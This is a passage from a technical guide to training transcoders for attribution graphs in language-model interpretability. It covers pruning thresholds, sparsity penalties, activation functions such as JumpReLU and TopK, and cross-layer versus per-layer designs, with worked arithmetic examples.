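Starting from 10 features per layer, that is about 2,070 per layer and 74,500 per token, or 1.5 million feature nodes for a 20-token prompt. The measurements cover only a fourfold range, so the curve may well bend long before that point. But nothing in the measured range suggests that raising L0 is a practical way to get rid of error nodes.

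Adding features while keeping the number of active ones fixed works better. In the same study, FVU was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the total number of features in each layer. Doubling $m$ lowered the FVU by about 11%, slightly more than doubling $k$ did, and added no feature nodes to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also found that larger CLTs had lower error at roughly the same L0 on their 18-layer model.

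Increasing the total number of features means training and storing a larger transcoder, and halving the FVU this way would take about 76 times as many features. Larger transcoders also tend to split one concept into several narrower features, which leaves more nodes for the reader to group by hand. But for someone with computing power to spare, increasing the total number of features is a better first step than increasing L0.

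### How the pruning algorithm works

Training controls the average number of active features over all kinds of text. Pruning can use each feature's influence on a particular prediction, which isn't available during training. For example, a feature that tracks an open quotation mark may help to reconstruct the MLP output but have almost no effect on the next word. Pruning will remove this feature from the graph even if training with a sparsity penalty keeps it active.

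The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues removes nodes first and then edges:

1. Calculate every node's total influence on the output logits.
2. Sort the nodes from most to least influential, and keep a running total of their influence.
3. Keep nodes as long as the running total is at most 80% of the sum. Delete the others.
4. Recalculate the input shares and influence in the smaller graph.
5. Score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence on the logits.
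6. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total score.

The toy graph from the previous section shows how the first three steps work. The influences of its five source nodes on the logit add up to 2.05.

| Node | Influence on the logit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.65 | 32% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 59% |
| F2 | 0.50 | 83% |
| R2 (error) | 0.20 | 93% |
| R1 (error) | 0.15 | 100% |

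With a threshold of 85%, the algorithm keeps the embedding and both features and deletes the error nodes. The graph now looks fully explained, although 35% of the influence on the logit started in the deleted nodes. Calculating the replacement score from the pruned graph alone would give 1.0 instead of 0.65. A pruned graph should therefore come with the full graph's score.

With the default threshold of 80%, the algorithm also deletes F2, because F2 takes the running total to 83%. The half of the logit's input that came through F2 now counts as error, and the replacement score falls from 0.65 to 0.30. The drop is this large only because the graph is tiny, whereas in a graph with thousands of nodes, each one adds very little to the running total.

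Edge pruning removes less at the default settings. In the version of the toy graph with both features, a 98% threshold keeps all five edges. A 90% threshold would remove only the direct edge from the embedding to the logit, which has the lowest score.

On real prompts, the default settings reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, depending on the length of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

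For long prompts, researchers can avoid building the full graph. They start at the logits, trace back from the most influential nodes found so far, and stop once they have explored a set number. Nodes they haven't explored yet count as error. This saves most of the backward passes that a high L0 would otherwise require.

Scoring a pruned graph also requires a rule for counting the removed features. Lindsey and colleagues add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token position before taking absolute values. Suppose a feature receives +5 from feature A, +10 from B, −9 from C and +1 from an error node, and that B, C and the error node are all at the same layer and position. If pruning removes B and C, the error node's contribution becomes 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, which is 2 of 7 units, or 29% of the input. Taking absolute values first would give 20 of 25 units, or 80%.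 Scores for pruned graphs are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same code.

### What each threshold costs

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt at four thresholds. In that prompt, the model has to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score | Completeness lost per 10 nodes removed |
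|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.043 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses very little. Pruning from 55 to 27 loses about ten times as much per node, because only the influential nodes are left. This result comes from a single prompt, but the pattern should be common, since the algorithm always removes the least influential nodes first.

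A graph with 55 nodes is small enough to study node by node, and a pruning threshold of 0.80 is a reasonable place to start. At that threshold, though, an average of 30% of the remaining nodes' input is missing from the graph, either because it came from error nodes or because pruning removed its source. Raising the threshold brings back pruned nodes, but researchers need a better transcoder to trace a path past an error node.

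Pruning doesn't seem to change the kinds of features in the late layers very much. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the share of nodes that were near copies of single MLP neurons. In the last third of Gemma 3 4B's layers, this share was between 56% and 61% whether they pruned the graph to 10 or 100 features per token. Near copies were less common in early layers, and tighter pruning reduced their share further. So, at least in early layers, pruning doesn't mainly remove the features that differ most from neurons.

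### Training for five to ten times the final size

To test training sparsity and pruning together, Lindsey and colleagues took GPT-2 CLTs of the same design, trained to different L0 values, and pruned each one's graphs at a range of thresholds. This produced many graphs of similar final size, some from sparse CLTs with little pruning and some from dense CLTs with heavy pruning.

For a given final size, moderately pruned graphs from a denser CLT had the best replacement scores. Unpruned graphs from a very sparse CLT did worse, as did very heavily pruned graphs. The researchers estimate that the L0 in training should be about 5 to 10 times the number of features per token wanted in the finished graph.

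The paper doesn't explain the result in detail, but an invented example may show why it happens. Suppose the finished graph should have 10 features per token.

- **Training for 10.** The transcoder uses its 10 features to reconstruct the MLP outputs as a whole. Perhaps only 4 of them affect this prediction. The other 6 are wasted, and anything relevant that didn't make the first 10 is in the error nodes, where pruning can't recover it.
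- **Training for 80.** Perhaps 15 of the 80 active features affect the prediction. Pruning keeps the 10 most influential and loses little.
- **Training for 2,000.** With so weak a limit on activity, the relevant influence might be spread over 300 features, each with a small part. The 10 strongest carry only a fraction of it, and the other 290 count as error once pruning removes them.

Ameisen and colleagues' default settings are near the upper end of the recommended range. Their 18-layer CLT has 88 active features per token, and pruning removes about 90% of nodes, leaving roughly 9 per token.

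The rule also helps with choosing among released transcoders. For Gemma 3 1B, the PLTs with an L0 of 10 have 260 active features per token. Pruning by a factor of 5 to 10 leaves 26 to 52 per token, or about 500 to 1,000 feature nodes on a 20-token prompt, which is a lot to read but possible with a good viewing tool. The same pruning would leave 5,000 to 10,000 nodes for the PLTs with an L0 of 100. Making those graphs readable would take pruning by a factor of 50 or more, the kind of heavy pruning that did poorly on GPT-2. The CLT with an L0 of 150 would have 300 to 600 feature nodes left after pruning by a factor of 5 to 10, and the CLT with an L0 of 50 would have 100 to 200.

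The estimate is rough because it comes mainly from CLTs trained briefly on a small, old model. But a researcher doesn't need to hit the target exactly. On Zhuo and colleagues' curve, an L0 off by a factor of two changes the FVU by only about 9%.

### When the sparsity penalty is too strong

A sparsity penalty that is too strong can leave out some relevant features or, worse, stop nearly all the features in a layer from activating. That layer then contributes little but error nodes to every graph.

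In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) trained PLTs with 4,096 features for each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, at first with the same sparsity penalty coefficient, $10^{-6}$, in every layer. Layers 6 to 31 trained stably, but layers 0 and 2 to 5 collapsed. In layer 0, an average of 2.7 features were active per token, and 99.29% of the features were dead. They report that removing the penalty from the collapsed layers made the features active again without worsening reconstruction.

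The reported results for the repaired layers are hard to interpret. The text gives an explained variance above 98% in all 32 layers, but the table gives 21% for layer 3 and 44% for layer 5. The table also lists no dead features in any layer. According to a note to the table, the fixed coefficient of $10^{-6}$ caused the poor results in some layers, so at least some of the table's figures probably describe the transcoders before the repair. Either way, the same penalty clearly had very different effects at different depths, with an L0 in the table of 2.5 in layer 0 and 1,376 in layer 31.

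A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length 1, and the part of the MLP output that it could reconstruct has length $s$. If its activation is $a$, its part of the training loss is

$$(s - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The loss is lowest at $a = s - \lambda/2$. If $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero, so the feature stays off. A layer with short output vectors can therefore lose nearly all its features under a penalty that hardly affects a layer with long ones. The effect of a coefficient as small as $10^{-6}$ depends on the scale of the outputs and on whether the code sums or averages the squared error over the vector's dimensions.

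Scale often differs greatly between layers. McDougall and colleagues report that the typical length of activation vectors in Gemma 3 can vary by several orders of magnitude, so they rescale the vectors before training to make the same settings work everywhere. Zhuo and colleagues also rescale the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer. Short output vectors in the early layers would explain most of the collapse in Llama-2, although Wagle and colleagues don't test this. Layer 1 didn't collapse and had an L0 of 179, so depth alone can't be the cause.

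A collapse is also hard to reverse. With a standard ReLU activation, a feature that is never active gets no training signal from the reconstruction loss, so it stays dead even if the penalty later weakens. Researchers therefore usually begin with many active features and reduce the number slowly. McDougall and colleagues raise the penalty from zero over the first 50,000 training steps. Zhuo and colleagues start with 3,600 active features per token and reduce this to 360 over about a quarter of the training run.

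Averaging L0 across layers can hide a collapse in individual layers. In the table for Llama-2, four of the first six layers have fewer than 6 active features each, while the last five layers account for more than half of the total. The average is about 221 per layer, which on its own would suggest that the transcoders are, if anything, too dense. Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking training metrics separately for each layer, at least for CLTs, and the Llama-2 results suggest doing the same for PLTs.

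But a low L0 in one layer isn't always a fault. When Zhuo and colleagues let training distribute the 360 active features freely, layer 16 received an average of 14.36 and the last layer only 0.90. Features from earlier layers of a CLT can write to the last layer, so the last layer needs few of its own. No layer's FVU was more than 2.2 percentage points higher than when every layer had 10 active features. In layer 3 of Llama-2, by contrast, 2.7 active features left 79% of the variance unexplained. Researchers have to check each layer's reconstruction error as well as its L0 to tell the two cases apart.

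## Choosing the activation function and the sparsity penalty

Two transcoders with the same L0 can leave different amounts of the MLP output in error nodes. Part of the difference comes from the activation function and the sparsity penalty, if the function needs one. Researchers developed most of these functions and penalties for sparse autoencoders, which have the same kind of encoder and decoder as a per-layer transcoder (PLT).

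Suppose a transcoder has six features, with these pre-activations on one token:

$$p = (5,\; 2,\; 1.2,\; 0.6,\; 0.2,\; -1)$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the decoder vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the positive pre-activations are the correct strengths. The squared error is then the sum of the squared differences between the activations and those strengths.

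### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The ReLU function sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged:

$$a_i = \max(p_i, 0)$$

With no penalty, five features are active in the example and the error is zero. An L1 penalty lowers each activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets any activation smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda = 2$, the activations become (4, 1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0).

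The penalty has removed the two weakest features, which adds 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4 to the squared error. But it has also made each of the other three too small by 1, which adds 3. Most of the error therefore comes from features that the transcoder found. In an attribution graph, a fifth of the first feature's contribution and half of the second's would move to the error node. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives this shrinkage as one reason to abandon the L1 penalty.

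### The tanh penalty

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an early attempt to avoid this shrinkage with the tanh penalty, which Ameisen and colleagues later used in their CLT loss. For decoder vectors of length 1, it reduces to

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\,a_i)$$

The slope of the penalty determines how hard training pushes an activation towards zero. The table gives the values for $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$.

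| Activation | L1 penalty | Tanh penalty | Slope of the tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 2.24 |
| Total | 9 | 4.65 | |

The total of 4.65 is close to 5, the number of active features, and a larger $c$ would bring it closer. Shrinking the three strong activations slightly would barely lower the penalty. If training could set each activation separately, the lowest loss would come from dropping the two weak features and leaving the other three practically unchanged, which would give an error of 0.4.

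But the flat slope also preserves features that aren't worth keeping. Setting the activation of 0.6 to zero would lower the loss, because it would add 0.36 to the error and subtract 0.98 from the penalty. The slope at 0.6 is only 0.13, though, so gradient descent may never get the activation to zero.

### JumpReLU and its learned threshold

Even with a penalty that causes no shrinkage, ReLU has a problem of its own. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 5 when its concept is present and 0.6 when it is absent. To turn the feature off in the second case, training has to lower its bias by 0.6, which also reduces the activation in the first case to 4.4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, solve this with JumpReLU, which gives each feature a threshold $\theta_i$:

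$$a_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If all the thresholds are 1, the example becomes (5, 2, 1.2, 0, 0, 0). Three features are active at full strength, and the error is 0.4.

The difficulty is training the thresholds. Raising $\theta_3$ from 1 to 1.01 changes nothing on this token, because the third pre-activation is 1.2. The gradient is therefore zero, and ordinary training would never move the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which replaces the gradient with an approximation during the backward pass. When a pre-activation is within a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold, they set

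$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_0}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

and outside the window they set both to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the window runs from 0.75 to 1.25, so only the third feature's threshold gets a signal from this token.

The approximation is wrong for any single token but about right on average. Suppose the window is 0.5 wide and 1% of tokens have a pre-activation inside it. Raising the threshold by 0.01 moves it past about a fiftieth of those tokens, so the feature turns off on about 0.02% of all tokens. The estimator also gives 1% × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02%.

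Rajamanoharan and colleagues combine JumpReLU with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its strength. In the simplified example, dropping an activation of size $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the error and reduces the penalty by $\lambda$. Training therefore moves the threshold towards $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 1 when $\lambda = 1$.

JumpReLU's performance depends heavily on the training recipe. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original version needed around two billion tokens, and that L0 barely fell during the first billion. Training went much more smoothly with the recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which uses the tanh penalty and passes straight-through gradients to the encoder as well as the thresholds.

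The recipe also uses a window of width 2, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 0.001. Differences in data scaling account for at most part of this gap. A wider window probably speeds up training because more pre-activations fall inside it, but it also makes the gradient estimates more biased.

### A quadratic penalty with a target

With the penalties so far, researchers have to find the $\lambda$ that gives the L0 they want by trial and error. McDougall and colleagues used a penalty with a target $T$ for the JumpReLU transcoders in Gemma Scope 2. Writing $L$ for the number of active features, the penalty and its derivative are

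$$P(L) = \frac{2\lambda}{T}(L - T)^2, \qquad \frac{dP}{dL} = \frac{4\lambda}{T}(L - T)$$

The derivative of the penalty determines how strongly training pushes towards fewer features, and it is zero at the target, $L = T$. An extra feature nearly always reduces the reconstruction error a little, so minimising that error still pushes towards more features. Training therefore tends to stop with $L$ above $T$.

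In the six-feature example, let $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. With three active features, the penalty is 1. Dropping the third feature would remove the penalty but add 1.2², or 1.44, to the error, so the transcoder keeps the feature. With $\lambda = 2$, dropping it would reduce the penalty by 2, and the transcoder would reach the target of two active features.

More generally, if one more feature reduces the error by $g$, the two pulls balance at

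$$L = T\left(1 + \frac{g}{4\lambda}\right)$$

Zhuo and colleagues used this penalty with a target of 360 features per token over the whole model and ended with 452, an overshoot of 26%. With their final $\lambda$ of 5, the pull at 452 features is 4 × 5 × 92 / 360, or about 5.1. Doubling $\lambda$ would at best have halved the overshoot, leaving about 406 features. They also found that many features die if L0 falls too fast, so a stronger penalty risks killing features.

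The formula also gives a stronger gradient than its description suggests. McDougall and colleagues say the gradient roughly matches that of an ordinary count penalty when L0 is twice the target. But the derivative there is $4\lambda$, and it matches the ordinary penalty's $\lambda$ when L0 is 1.25 times the target. Someone who copies $\lambda$ from a run with an ordinary penalty could therefore start with a gradient several times stronger than intended.

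In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a similar penalty failed to keep L0 at its target of 256 with noise added to the pre-activations. L0 fell to 122 in one run and overshot the target by 30% in another. TopK and BatchTopK kept L0 fixed under the same noise.

### TopK, BatchTopK and pooling over layers

TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero:

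$$a_i = \begin{cases} \max(p_i, 0) & \text{if } p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so nothing shrinks the activations. With $k = 3$, the example becomes (5, 2, 1.2, 0, 0, 0), as it did with JumpReLU.

TopK's drawback is that it keeps the same number of features on every token. Suppose the pre-activations on a second token are (3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −1). TopK keeps the 0.4 on this token but drops the 0.6 on the first. The total error is 0.41.

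*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead selects the $n \times k$ largest values in a batch of $n$ tokens. In this example, the method keeps the six largest values across both tokens, four from the first and two from the second. The error falls to 0.21 with the same average L0.

An attribution graph is for a single prompt, though, and a feature's activity shouldn't depend on which other texts are in the batch. After training, researchers therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold, which is the average of the smallest surviving activations from many batches. In the two-token batch, the smallest is 0.5.

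A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also allows a third kind of selection. Zhuo and colleagues pool the features of all layers on one token and keep the $K$ with the highest scores, a method they call Cross-Layer TopK. The score is the activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vectors taken together:

$$s_i^\ell = \max(p_i^\ell, 0)\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

Suppose the first three features in the example are in layer 1 and the other three in layer 2. Per-layer TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 5 and 2 in layer 1, and 0.6 and 0.2 in layer 2. It drops the 1.2, which gives an error of 1.44. Pooling keeps the four largest values, three of them from layer 1. It drops the 0.2 instead, which gives an error of 0.04.

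### Reviving dead features

All these methods can leave some features dead. With an L1 penalty, a feature may stop activating before its direction becomes useful. With TopK, a feature that is never among the $k$ largest gets no gradient. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. A dead feature doesn't appear in any graph, but it reduces the number of usable features and so increases the reconstruction error.

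One countermeasure is to initialize each encoder vector to point in the same direction as its decoder vector. This makes sense for sparse autoencoders, whose input and target are the same. When the input and target differ, as in a transcoder, Anthropic's 2025 recipe initializes the encoder vectors randomly. It also sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 features are active on each token when training starts.

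Gao and colleagues add a second loss term that trains dead features to predict what the live ones missed. If $e = y - \hat{y}$ is the reconstruction error and $\hat{e}$ is the output of the strongest dead features, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

With this auxiliary loss and matched encoder and decoder vectors, only 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature autoencoder were dead. Zhuo and colleagues use the same loss for their TopK CLTs, with $\alpha = 1/32$.

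Anthropic's recipe has a different term, the pre-activation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = \lambda_P \sum_i \max(\theta_i - p_i,\, 0)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The pre-activation loss pushes the pre-activation of every inactive feature up towards its threshold. The push is the same whether or not the feature would improve the reconstruction, because the formula doesn't contain the MLP output. Dead features can therefore start activating without being useful. Lindsey and colleagues warn that keeping such features alive can create a false impression of improvement. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues is less prone to this because it trains dead features to reduce the remaining error.

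The percentage of dead features also depends on how many tokens a feature must go without activating before researchers count it as dead. Gao and colleagues use a threshold of 10 million tokens, and Zhuo and colleagues use about 8.2 million. A feature for a concept that comes up once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead, even if it worked perfectly.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data, found more dead features in BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, even with an auxiliary loss. Most of these features still activated occasionally. Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of how often each feature activates, which shows a decline before the feature stops activating. To test whether revived features are useful, researchers could switch them off and measure how much the reconstruction error rises.

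### Features that are active too often

The opposite fault is a feature that activates on a large share of tokens. In 2024, Anthropic found that the tanh penalty gave a better tradeoff between L0 and accuracy than L1, often by a wide margin. But the features were much harder to interpret, and the most frequent ones were active on more than 10% of tokens. Stronger penalties didn't remove them, and the researchers stopped pursuing the method. A year later, Anthropic's recipe combined the same penalty with JumpReLU.

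Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more of these frequent features with JumpReLU and TopK than with gated autoencoders, the design from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They tended to be less interpretable, and made up less than 0.06% of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, or at most 78 features. But 78 features that are each active on at least 10% of tokens would add about 8 to L0, which would be a noticeable share of the nodes in an attribution graph with 50 features per token.

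McDougall and colleagues add a penalty for high-frequency features. JumpReLU makes this possible because the straight-through estimator provides a gradient for how often each feature activates. An aggressive version of the penalty removed every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

That result shows little about what happened to the information in those features. If they represented something common, such as a token's position in the text, the transcoder must either split it among several rarer features or leave it in the error nodes. Splitting it can improve the frequency statistics without making the graph easier to read, so a frequency penalty's effect on the replacement score is worth measuring too.

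### Four activation functions on Qwen3-8B-Base

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of activation functions for CLTs. They trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base with 32,768 features per layer and scored them all on the same 100 prompts. L0 is measured across the whole model.

| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
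| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 3.0% (in training) | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The best-controlled comparison is between Cross-Layer TopK and per-layer TopK, which have the same L0 and training settings. Pooling across layers lowered the FVU by only about half a percentage point but raised the replacement score by 0.04.

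The gain came from moving features to the layers that are hardest to reconstruct. Per-layer TopK gives every layer 10 active features. Cross-Layer TopK gave 12 to 14 to most of layers 10 to 22, and the extra features came mainly from the last layers. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of features a layer had under Cross-Layer TopK had a correlation of 0.85 with its FVU under per-layer TopK. The FVU fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in layers 15 to 19, which had the largest errors.

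The first layers don't fit this pattern. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it is easy to reconstruct, probably because early features in a CLT can contribute to all later layers. Reconstruction improved in the first 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. JumpReLU distributed its features in a similar but more extreme way, and its FVU was higher than Cross-Layer TopK's in every layer.

BatchTopK had the lowest FVU during training, 26.98% at an L0 of 360 active features. When Zhuo and colleagues replaced the batch selection with thresholds, L0 fell to 289 and FVU rose by about two points. According to their fitted curve, the drop in L0 explains only about 0.8 of those points. The rest presumably comes from thresholds that remove the wrong features.

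Zhuo and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each feature, using only the batches in which that feature was active. A rare feature is active mainly in batches where it is unusually strong, so its threshold comes out too high. The original BatchTopK method uses every batch to estimate one threshold for all features. A single threshold on the scores might therefore avoid some of the loss.

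Despite this disadvantage, BatchTopK matched per-layer TopK's replacement score with 71 fewer active features, although its completeness score was slightly lower. The scores are averages over 100 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### The worst error and the second-best replacement score

Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's high replacement score to its 452 active features. The completeness scores suggest how the extra features could outweigh a larger error.

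The two scores imply that backward walks average 3.8 to 4.0 steps for all four methods, so JumpReLU's walks were no shorter than the others. The difference must come from the share of error at each step, which was 10.3% for JumpReLU and 10.6% for per-layer TopK.

JumpReLU's squared error was 16% larger than per-layer TopK's, which makes a typical error vector about 8% longer. If the edges from error nodes also grew by 8%, the total from features would have to grow by 11% for the error share to fall from 10.6% to 10.3%. That is quite plausible, even if some of the extra contributions cancel out, because JumpReLU had 26% more active features and each one adds the absolute value of its edges to the total.

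So JumpReLU's second place doesn't show that it explains more of the model than per-layer TopK does. It might have scored lower with 360 active features, but Zhuo and colleagues have no JumpReLU CLT with that many to compare.

### Why earlier studies favoured JumpReLU

Other groups had found JumpReLU equal to the alternatives or slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones, and often a little better. Ameisen and colleagues chose JumpReLU with a tanh penalty for their CLTs because it did modestly better than the alternatives on error and L0, though they suspected that other combinations could do about as well.

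On GPT-2 small, Lindsey and colleagues got the best replacement scores for CLTs with JumpReLU, and ReLU with a tanh penalty scored slightly lower. For PLTs, JumpReLU and TopK scored about the same. All three activation functions performed similarly on Llama 3.2 1B.

The poor result on Qwen3-8B-Base may therefore be due more to how Zhuo and colleagues trained JumpReLU than to the function itself. Anthropic published its training method two months before *Circuit Tracing*, and Ameisen and colleagues probably used something close to it for their CLTs. Both groups scale their data the same way, so the settings are comparable.

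| Setting | Anthropic's 2025 recipe | JumpReLU run of Zhuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | Tanh | Quadratic, with a target of 360 |
| Penalty increases over | The whole training run | The first quarter of the run |
| Width of the straight-through window | 2 | 1 |
| Starting threshold | About 1.1 | About 0.03 |
| Loss for dead features | Pre-activation loss | Pre-activation loss |

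The faster increase in the penalty is a likely cause of the dead features, since Zhuo and colleagues found that many features die when L0 falls too quickly. They also revived dead features differently in the TopK runs, using the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues. The gap between 41.2% and 3% dead features therefore reflects different countermeasures as well as different activation functions.

Dead features probably explain only part of the high FVU. The curves fitted by Zhuo and colleagues predict an FVU of about 26.3% for a Cross-Layer TopK CLT with 452 active features. If 41.2% of its features were dead, the predicted FVU would be about 28.5%, assuming that dead features have the same effect as removing them from the dictionary. Dead features would then account for roughly two of the six percentage points between 26.3% and JumpReLU's 32.17%. The quadratic penalty, the low starting thresholds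 and the greater depth of the model may each have contributed to the rest, but no experiment has separated their effects.

Anthropic's recipe doesn't guarantee good results either. *CLT-Forge* follows it for initialisation and training, but on GPT-2 the number of dead features still grew as the penalty increased. Reconstruction was best early in training and got worse as L0 fell.

Together, the studies give good evidence that pooling over layers improves TopK for CLTs, but much weaker evidence that TopK is better than a well-tuned JumpReLU. A fair test would train JumpReLU with the tanh penalty on Qwen3-8B-Base, adjust it until L0 is close to 360, and use the same method to revive dead features in both CLTs.

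### What speaks for each choice

Cross-Layer TopK is probably the best starting point for training a CLT on a limited budget. It reaches the chosen L0 in the first run, whereas JumpReLU usually needs several runs to find the right penalty. The fixed number of active features also makes it easier to skip the inactive ones when computing the output. Skipping them and dividing the work better among 128 GPUs cut the time for one training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds.

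Pooling complicates experiments on the finished CLT. Whether a feature in layer 3 is active depends on the scores in all 36 layers, including later ones. This isn't a problem for attribution graphs, because the original model has already produced the input to every layer. But if a researcher changes a feature in layer 3 and wants to run the replacement model forward, the inputs to the later layers don't exist yet. The researcher has to keep the original selection of features or replace it with thresholds, which can introduce the same kind of error as in BatchTopK.

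JumpReLU avoids this because each feature's activity depends only on its own pre-activation and threshold. It therefore suits researchers who plan many interventions and can do several training runs. Separate thresholds may also help at high L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that JumpReLU's thresholds varied more between features as L0 rose in sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The LessWrong post, which reports results from the same project, found that JumpReLU features were more useful than BatchTopK features for simple classification tasks at high L0.

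The tanh penalty has worked better with JumpReLU in CLTs, while the quadratic penalty is convenient when an approximate L0 is good enough. Anyone using the quadratic penalty should report the measured L0, not the target.

Pooling over layers isn't possible for PLTs trained one layer at a time. Plain TopK is the simplest option for them, and it did about as well as JumpReLU on GPT-2. BatchTopK is worth trying when some tokens need many more features than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, it beat TopK at every $k$ tested on Gemma 2 2B. Researchers should measure its L0 and FVU again after setting the thresholds, because the figures from training can be too optimistic.

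ReLU with a tanh penalty is a reasonable baseline, but there is little reason to train a new transcoder with an L1 penalty. If a graph uses an existing L1 transcoder, its error nodes will probably contain part of the contribution of features that are already in the graph.

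## Choosing per-layer or cross-layer transcoders

All four transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues compared were cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), including Per-Layer TopK, which selects features layer by layer but still lets each feature write to every later layer. Choosing a transcoder also involves deciding whether features should write to later layers. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are much smaller, but their graphs are longer and more of the influence starts in error nodes. CLTs give shorter graphs, possibly in part because they skip steps that the original model takes.

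### Why sparsity pressure shortens CLT graphs

Language models often write the same information to the residual stream in many layers. Ameisen and colleagues connect this to the length of the residual stream vector, which in many models grows exponentially with depth. The normalisation layers divide by that length, so information from an early layer fades unless later layers write it again.

Suppose six layers in a row write "Copenhagen". PLTs need a feature in each layer, which adds six to the whole-model L0. A CLT can use one feature with six decoder vectors, which adds one.

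The tanh penalty hardly changes this. The penalty depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which is only $\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ vectors of norm 1. The table shows the penalty, in multiples of $\lambda$, for an activation $a$ with $c\,a = 1$.

| Layers written to | One CLT feature | A separate feature in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 6.85 |

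Cross-Layer TopK has no penalty, but its ranking favours features that write to many layers, because every extra decoder vector raises a feature's score.

Early features benefit most, because each feature counts once toward sparsity no matter how many layers it writes to. In a 36-layer model, a feature in the first layer can contribute to 36 MLP outputs and a feature in the last layer to only one. The same pressure that merges six Copenhagen features into one therefore also favors early features that write the result of a later computation directly, skipping the steps in between.

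### Path length, completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with PLTs on their 18-layer model, using 10 million features in total for each.

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

It isn't entirely clear whether these numbers are averages over many prompts or values for single example graphs. The accompanying plots show means for unpruned graphs on 260 prompts from pretraining text, but the tables link each row to a single example graph, one for a capital-city analogy and one for a sentence about telephone interviews.

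The compounding rule gives a rough check that is not in the paper. If every step is as well explained as the completeness score suggests, the replacement score should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the PLTs, and both are close to the reported scores. There would be no particular reason for path lengths from one prompt to fit scores from another this well, so the figures are probably averages.

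By the same rule, most of the CLT's advantage comes from shorter paths, and very little from better explanations of individual nodes. If the PLTs kept their completeness score of 0.78 but had the CLT's path length of 2.3, their replacement score would be about 0.56. If they kept their path length but had the CLT's completeness score, their replacement score would rise only to 0.44. The value of the higher score depends on whether the shorter paths are faithful to the model.

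### The cost in decoder parameters

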